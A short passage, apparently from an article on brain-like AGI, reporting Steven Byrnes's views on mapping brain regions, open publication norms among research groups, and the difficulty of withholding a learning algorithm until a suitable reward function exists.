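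Such discoveries may be hard to separate, because a whole-brain map shows both the cortex and the hypothalamus. Researchers could map the hypothalamus and brainstem first, which would make sense on either view.

Byrnes says that most groups working towards brain-like AGI, including Astera, where he works, are committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly. He adds that most also dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it is easy to avoid. If one of them found the learning algorithm, many others could have it within months. The group could withhold the algorithm until somebody had a reward function worth combining with it, but it would have to trust its rivals to do the same.
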